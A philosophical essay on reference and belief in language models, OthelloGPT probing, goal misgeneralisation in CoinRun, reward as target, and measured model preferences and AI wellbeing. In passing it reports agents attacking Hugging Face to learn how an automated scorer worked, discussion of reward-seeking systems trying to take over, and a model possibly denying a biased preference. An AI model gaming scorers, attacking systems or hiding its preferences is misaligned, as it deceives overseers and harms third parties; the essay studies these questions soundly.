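Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that models don't learn from form alone, because the words in their training text have a history. Their example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would refer to nobody. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

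A model that learned from the sentence Luke read could write the same thing. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, whether it would be writing about Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. It needn't have met Peano or know much about him. They compare the model with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and gradually learns to exchange messages with people outside. Most of us would say that Izzy can write about Peano.

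But Izzy presumably intends to use words as other people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that borrowing a name requires such an intention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that Putnam required something similar, and would like to see experiments on whether models can defer to human speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but they warn against requiring too much, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a community of speakers. They leave open whether models have even an undemanding intention of this kind.

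Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend the view that models' words refer. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, as Mandelkern and Linzen report, they argue that the standard theories of reference are too human-centred to apply to models without modification. One of their proposals is that words can get their meaning from how readers would understand them, whatever produced the words, which makes the model's intentions irrelevant. However, Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a reader would understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind just as easily as one written by a person, so the proposal needs a way to distinguish the two.

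Even if a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris, we can infer little from that about what is going on inside the model. A photocopied guidebook also contains words that refer to Paris, but the photocopier has no beliefs about the city.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the comparison of language models to photocopiers. They use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. An obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program takes its words and grammar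 from people. Language models do something more complicated, but they too produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about the person using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the model can't have copied the connection from its training text.

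A bibliotechnist could say that the connection comes from the person who typed the request and intended the new name to refer to somebody. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a machine had produced the same request by accident. They also don't think the connection comes from the model's creators, since one team might build a model for conversation and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.

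The facts given with a name might be enough to determine whom it refers to, though this wouldn't explain every case. The model got "Committee of Public Safety" from people, and a name attached to a list of Robespierre's deeds might refer to whoever did them. This would explain GPT-4's answer. But if one of the facts had been true only of Danton, we would probably say that the model had made a mistake about Robespierre, which is easier to explain if it was using the name for Robespierre all along.

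Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him. They associate Davidson and Daniel Dennett with *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it, and treating it as rational, explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds this view at all plausible should therefore count such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. The evidence is modest, because Lederman and Mahowald present one example in detail and say that more work is needed to find out how reliably models can do this. An explanation can also fit everything a creature does without settling what its beliefs are about, as in the example of Emil's tea and coffee.

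### Training that rewards true answers

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use the term *referential grounding* for the connection between a language model's internal state and the thing in the world it represents. The peer-reviewed version (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics: the state must carry information about the thing, and some process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

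Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can meet the first condition through text alone. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Models likewise learn about Paris from people who have been there or have heard about it from others. For the second condition, they point to a later stage of training, in which workers rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If some state helps the model give true answers about Paris, training will tend to preserve it for that reason.

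A camera is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words and internal states to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, doesn't meet the second condition, because nothing in its training depends on whether it represents the world correctly.

This account faces the same difficulty as the example of the frog's flies and pellets. Suppose all the workers wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then reward the model for saying so. In most other cases the workers' beliefs are true, so training selects states that track both the truth and those beliefs, and it isn't clear which of the two the states have the function of tracking. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem remains unsolved.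 Even so, a state that tracked the workers' beliefs about Paris would be about more than the word "Paris", since those beliefs are about the city.

The workers' opinions matter less when success doesn't depend on them. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots trained on pictures, language and movement together, so that some of their states persist because they help the robots change their surroundings in a particular way. For example, a robot that is supposed to pick up a cup succeeds if it ends up holding the cup.

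A different objection is that the account attributes content too freely. A reader of the blog post points out that engineers also tune ordinary controllers, such as those that keep an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide them successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents temperature, because they don't claim that referential grounding is enough for having a mind or understanding language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, a 2023 paper, asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether models could do just as well without it. The value of referential grounding may be that it distinguishes a state about Paris from a state about a word, though it doesn't make the state about Paris a *belief*.

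### A network that had seen only moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite research that estimated the approximate coordinates of cities from language models' internal states, with better than chance accuracy. This suggests that the states carry information about where cities such as Paris are. But it is easy to find some way of matching one set of things with another, so a match alone doesn't show that the states represent places. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a paper from June 2026, suggests that if models' states do refer to things, this is because people's dealings with things have left traces in how words are related, and training has turned those traces into stable numerical relations.

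Researchers can test more in a small, artificial world, where they know every relevant fact and can alter the network's states to see what happens. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game. The list of moves records only where the players put new discs, so anyone who wants to know the colours has to work them out.

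Li and colleagues trained a small network to continue such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 words, one for each tile that starts empty. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained it again without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. A network trained on only about 112,000 championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time.

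To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used *probes*. A probe is a small separate program that learns to guess some fact from the numbers inside a network. Here it had to guess whether each tile was black, white or empty. A *linear* probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, while a nonlinear one can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. These were the lowest error rates at any layer of the network:

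| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the trained networks but not from the untrained one, so the information can't have come entirely from the probes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this result to hearing someone call out legal moves in your game and then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board.

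The network might not use the information a probe finds in it when predicting moves. Li and colleagues tested this in a network trained on Othello games by changing its internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one tile, then letting the network finish its calculation. They compared the moves it rated most likely with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. So the network was using the information that the probes had found.

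### My disc and your disc

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes could recover the board when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way because their probes predicted whether a disc was black or white. Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" worked even on a single-layer network. They point out that these labels suit the network because it chooses moves for black and white in turn.

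Some arithmetic shows why the choice matters. For any disc, let *c* be 1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. Let *m* be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then:

*c* = *m* × *t*

If the network represents *m* and *t* as separate numbers, a linear probe can read off either of them. But it can't read off *c*, because *c* is the product of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum of two numbers always equals their product. The linear probes for black and white did only slightly better than a probe that recognised the empty tiles and guessed the colour of each disc at random. Such a probe would be wrong about a quarter of the time, since about half the tiles are empty in a typical position.

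Nanda and colleagues' description also gave researchers a simpler way to intervene. Millière and Buckner explain in the second part of their introduction that a linear change to the network's activity is enough to change the moves it predicts. Later work has mostly supported this description. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They report that the models recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy and learned similar features of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes it as established that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

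The network's state could be read as being about whose disc it is rather than its colour, where "mine" means "belonging to the player about to move". The network also carries information about colour, since the nonlinear probes found it. But there is reason to doubt that any of its states is about *black*, because the lists of moves never mention colour. If white had moved first in every game, and every disc had had the opposite colour, the lists would have been exactly the same. So nothing in the training could have made a state about black discs rather than the discs of whoever moved first. The watchman with three lamps had the same problem.

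We could even replace the board with 64 cups and the discs with two kinds of bean, and the lists of moves would be the same. In the 20 million random games, a computer generated the moves, so nobody placed any discs. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a game has its own world of positions and pieces, defined by its rules, and that a network can represent this world without representing wood or plastic. This seems right, and it is already more than representing words, because the network tracks discs changing colour, which the lists don't record. But Othello is an unusually easy case because its rules determine everything there is to know about a position. There is more to know about Paris than the relations between "Paris" and other words can determine.

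### Lists of a model's beliefs

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief. One challenge it sets is *thought logging*, which would take a complete description of a system's computations and produce a running list of what the system believes, wants and so on. A more ambitious version would add the system's reasons for each attitude, or the mechanism responsible for it. We can do this for people only in a very limited way, mostly by watching what they do, but with a computer program we at least have access to all the computations.

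Chalmers allows that the logger may also need facts about the system's environment. If the dependence thesis is true, the logger will need them, because it would have to give different entries about water to two identical networks, one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. The logger would also have to choose how to word its entries. For the Othello network, an entry could be "D3 is black" or "D3 belongs to the player about to move", and we can't tell from the computations alone which is better.

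Someone also has to decide which states count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, some of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state should generally match the truth on matters the model can be expected to know about.
- *Coherence*: if the state treats a sentence as very probable, it should treat the sentence's negation as very improbable.
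- *Uniformity*: the model should mark sentences as true in the same way whatever they are about.
- *Use*: what the model does should depend on the state.

They don't think accuracy or coherence is enough on its own. For example, many different patterns in a large network could satisfy the laws of probability, including patterns that have nothing to do with belief. Uniformity helps because researchers who have found how a model marks truths about geography can look for the same mark on other subjects, where they don't already know what the model believes.

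The Othello network does well on accuracy and use. If we treat black's turns and white's turns as separate subjects, something like uniformity also favours reading its code as "mine" rather than "black", since the same simple code goes with a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. But the network deals with only one small game, so it can't show the uniformity Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind. They admit that on many accounts of belief, including Schwitzgebel's, a believer needn't have any particular inner representation. Someone who holds such an account could accept that a model believes something without finding a state that meets the four standards.

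Even if we found such a state, we might not be able to say what the model believed. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that models may sort things in ways that don't match human concepts, because their training is so unlike a human life. Our best reports of a model's beliefs would then be only roughly right, as they are for Stich's dog.

### What someone who ascribes a belief to a model must accept

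Stroud's argument can't settle whether models have beliefs. Stroud starts from a premise the subjectivist accepts, that people have beliefs about colour, and works out what else the subjectivist has to accept. Someone who denies that models believe anything rejects the corresponding premise about models. We also can't infer that a state is about Paris just because we need the word "Paris" to describe it. We have to mention camels to describe a cloud as camel-shaped, but the cloud isn't about camels.

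The argument does apply to people who ascribe beliefs to a model. To use the standard of accuracy, researchers need their own opinions about which sentences are true. Li and colleagues had to know what the board looked like after each move before they could tell whether a probe's prediction was correct. If they had misunderstood the rule for changing colours, they would have looked for the wrong thing. They didn't have to believe that any actual discs existed, just as the reader of a detective novel doesn't have to believe the knife exists. But they already knew about real discs, as the reader already knows about real knives.

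Hana, who thinks that nothing is coloured, could try to do the same research on beliefs about colour. Suppose she finds a pattern that marks a model's true sentences about geography and arithmetic, and the same pattern appears with "Lemons are yellow". She thinks that sentence is false, but she can still conclude that the model believes it, because the pattern works as belief does on subjects where she and the model agree. So she can find the model wrong about a whole kind of fact, as the atheist finds the monks wrong about God. Stroud would reply that the pattern shows only that the model accepts the sentence, and that Hana still has to know what the sentence means. That is true, but she faced the same demand in Jones's case, and her answer is the same whether the believer is a person or a machine.

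## What an artificial agent wants

Training may not determine what a system's goals are, just as the Othello network's training couldn't make any of its states about black. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, a program sends back a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to collect more of it. If two results always occur together when the system is rewarded, training proceeds the same way whichever of them the system comes to pursue.

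### The coin and the right end

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing whether such systems can handle levels they haven't seen before. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps.

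Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on levels like these, with the coin always beside the wall at the right end. The network learned to play well from the screen image. When they put the coin in random places that the character could reach, the network still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skills in the new situation but earns little reward, because it seems to be pursuing something else.

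A character that keeps moving right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, and Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one that plays as if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have attracted it somewhat.

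Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety, as an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the training mazes spread the cheese over quite a large area.

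### Which object fits the behaviour

The coin and the right end are not the only things the agent might have been after. It might have wanted the wall, or simply to move right, or to receive reward. Langosco and colleagues separated two of these by letting the character pass through the end wall. These are the predictions and what happened:

| Suppose the agent wants | Coin in the middle of the level | End wall it can pass through |
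|---|---|---|
| The coin | It goes to the coin | It goes through only to reach a coin |
| The wall | It passes the coin | It stays at the wall |
| To move right | It passes the coin | It goes through |
| Reward | It goes wherever it expects reward | It goes wherever it expects reward |
| *What happened* | It usually passed the coin | It went through all 114 times |

"To move right" fits best. But just as we could swap tea and coffee throughout Emil's wants and beliefs, we can describe the agent's wants differently too. Perhaps it wants the coin but can't recognise one without a wall beside it, or wants reward and believes that reward lies to the right.

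Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues raises the same question about recognition. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Either it wanted yellow things, or it wanted yellow lines and mistook the gem for one. If we offered it a yellow line and a yellow gem together and it always chose the line, it could evidently tell them apart, and it would be hard to maintain that it had mistaken the gem for a line. More tests can make one swap after another less plausible, but each test also relies on assumptions about what the agent can recognise.

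### Looking at the training and inside the network

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) claims that a system can't have goals without a certain kind of history. He contrasts reinforcement learning with the training of AlexNet, a network that labels pictures. AlexNet's training supplied the correct label after every picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A system that learns by reinforcement often has to take steps that bring no immediate reward but make later reward possible. Butlin thinks this makes it an agent, whereas AlexNet only performs a function, as a heart does.

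One method he describes, Q-learning, shows how early steps get the credit. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step in the direction of

*R* + *γ* × Q(best next step) − Q(this step)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, and *γ* is a number that makes later reward count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the last jump of a level brings a reward of 10. With practice, the estimate for that jump approaches 10, the estimate for the step before it approaches 9, and the one before that 8.1. The CoinRun agents learned by a different method, but the example shows how a system can learn to work towards a distant reward. It doesn't show whether the system is aiming for the coin or the end of the level, because the numbers are the same whether we describe the last jump as reaching one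 or the other.

On a historical theory of desire, such as Papineau's, we might still say that the agent wants the coin, because the game rewarded it for touching the coin and not for reaching the wall. The agent would then fail to get what it wants whenever it runs past the coin. But Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Evolution explains why people have an appetite, but the appetite is for food, not for descendants. Butlin may be right that a system needs such a history to have goals, even if the history doesn't determine what they are.

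We could look inside the network instead. Langosco and colleagues' system had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no detectable difference. This seems to confirm that the agent wanted to reach the right-hand end of the level. But in the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and the actor moved the character straight through it. If the critic shows what the agent wants, the agent wants to be at the wall, but if the actor does, it wants to move right. The actor seems the better guide because it chooses the moves, but we learned what it was pursuing by watching its behaviour, not by looking inside the network.

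Interpretationists would look for whichever goal makes the best sense of everything the agent does. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for this:

probability of a goal, given a path ∝ (probability that an agent with that goal would take that path) × (probability of the goal beforehand)

Langosco and colleagues used related calculations in a small grid to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from a system with no goal. A program that reliably went to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when they changed its starting point had a probability of only 0.0674. The formula is less helpful for deciding whether an agent wants the coin or the right end of the level if we have seen only the training levels. An agent with either goal would take the same paths, so the answer depends entirely on which goal we thought more likely beforehand.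 Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful starting assumption is hard to find.

### Whether the agent wants reward

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily want reward, although people often assume it must. He thinks reward acts by changing the system's network during training, so the trained network needn't aim at reward.

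If he is right, the assumption resembles Russell's theory that a creature wants whatever ends its restlessness. Someone who says that the CoinRun agent must want reward also identifies the object of a want by its effect, in this case its effect on the agent's habits. A dog trained to sit with biscuits may sit because it wants a biscuit, out of habit, or because it likes the attention. We can't tell which just from knowing how it was trained. The case for wanting reward is even weaker in CoinRun, because the network learned from pictures of the level and had little opportunity to form any idea of reward itself.

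However, someone can say that an agent wants reward without making this mistake. A system that understands how its training works could perhaps predict which actions will score well and choose them for that reason. Turner suggests a way to tell. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. This test is Wittgensteinian because it identifies the want by what would fulfil it, not by what caused it. Moving the coin isn't such a test, because touching the coin still brings reward wherever it is.

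Turner limits his claim to certain training methods, including the one Langosco and colleagues used. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner and Gwern may partly be talking about different things. A training procedure can search for networks that collect more reward without producing networks that want reward, just as a breeder can select cows that give more milk without producing cows that want to give milk. Some of the networks it finds may still want reward, so we would have to test each system.

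Even "reward" can mean several things. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes systems that seek reward over a whole episode from systems that seek the return on a single action. The two kinds would behave alike in typical cases, but Redwood Research thinks the second might be less likely to try to take over.

A system may also come to pursue for its own sake something that used to be only a means. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest required a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The difference between means and ends also matters outside games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded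 that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### What a language model prefers

With a language model, we can simply ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their formula, each outcome has an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much its value fluctuates from one choice to the next:

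probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Φ converts the difference into a probability. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the larger models better, and their preferences were rarely circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples had one outcome preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Simple probes could recover much of the ranking from the models' internal states. Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

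A model's answers may depend on how we ask. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and combined the results, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent between every pair. It might be better to conclude that it had no preference to measure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, cite several earlier findings that models' judgements change with the wording and the order of the options. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing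 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets some values fluctuate more than others, so it allows some patterns that Chawla and colleagues' test excludes. But it can't produce that circle if each choice was made more often than its alternative, because the athlete's average value would have to be both higher and lower than the old woman's. The seven models were fairly small, and larger ones may be more consistent, as Mazeika and colleagues found.

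Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose a third of its answers follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Assuming several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than assuming one. But this also happened for half-lives, where there is nothing to prefer, so a good fit doesn't show that the rankings reflect what the model wants. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had such rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found that no single set of values could reproduce models' judgements of how much a *person* would pay for things.

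Even if a model's choices form one neat ranking of outcomes, the model might not want any of them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models whose choices fitted a ranking well. The fitted values correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. The model ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

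When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. By Stalnaker's definition, then, the models seem not to want what they choose, because they didn't do what they could to bring it about. The models produced worse work when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor, so what they read about the funding could affect what they did. This weakens the defence that they didn't believe in the sponsor. But the worse work may have been a trained reaction rather than a sign that the models cared about the result, since Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that training had probably taught models to avoid.

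Mazeika and colleagues found something closer to wanting when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. But the models were still answering questions about preferences. A woman who is good at guessing which paintings her sister likes could answer consistently on her sister's behalf without wanting to save any of them herself.

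### What would benefit such a system

On one theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems could have wellbeing on this theory. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that something that wanted a party would behave this way, on Stalnaker's view of desire as well as on Davidson's and Dennett's. They don't claim to have shown conclusively that any AI system has wellbeing.

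The object of this want, if it is one, is clearer than in CoinRun because someone wrote it down in English. But we can still doubt whether the agent wants a party or is continuing a story about someone who does. An actor playing Macbeth talks and acts like a man who wants the crown, without wanting it himself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the actor has other wants offstage that explain why he is playing Macbeth, whereas the Smallville agent has nothing else that would explain its behaviour better. That may be enough for an interpretationist, but it won't convince someone who thinks a desire needs more than well-organised behaviour.

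Some theories of desire deny that artificial agents want anything unless they are conscious. On the *hedonic* theory, to want a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when there seems to be one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a system without experiences would have no desires on this theory, but they think most theories of desire don't require such feelings. Others allow that a system might have desires but deny that satisfying them would necessarily benefit it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that only a sentient being has any welfare. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many who accept the desire theory of welfare count only "genuine" desires, to exclude certain compulsions. When an agent jumps against a wall until the game ends, its behavior looks more like a compulsion than the pursuit of a project.

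Suppose these doubts can be answered, and satisfying an agent's desires is good for it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) assumes a connection of this kind, and describes tests of a model's preferences as a way of measuring its welfare. To benefit the agent, we then need to know what it wants. If the CoinRun agent wants coins, we could help it by moving the coin into its path. If it wants to reach the right end, moving the coin wouldn't help and might stop it from getting there. If it wants reward, we could increase the reward number without changing the game. If it only wants to move right, it can't get what it wants once it meets a solid wall. A language model that switches between several rankings raises a further problem, because an outcome near the top of one may be near the bottom of another.

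On an ordinary training level, the agent gets the coin, reaches the end and receives reward all at once, so finishing the level satisfies it on any of these views and we don't have to choose between them. When the coin is in the middle, more tests may tell us what the agent wants. But if two candidates fit everything it would ever do, as well as its history and its internal states, there may be no fact about which of them it wants. There would then also be no fact about whether giving it only one of them benefits it.
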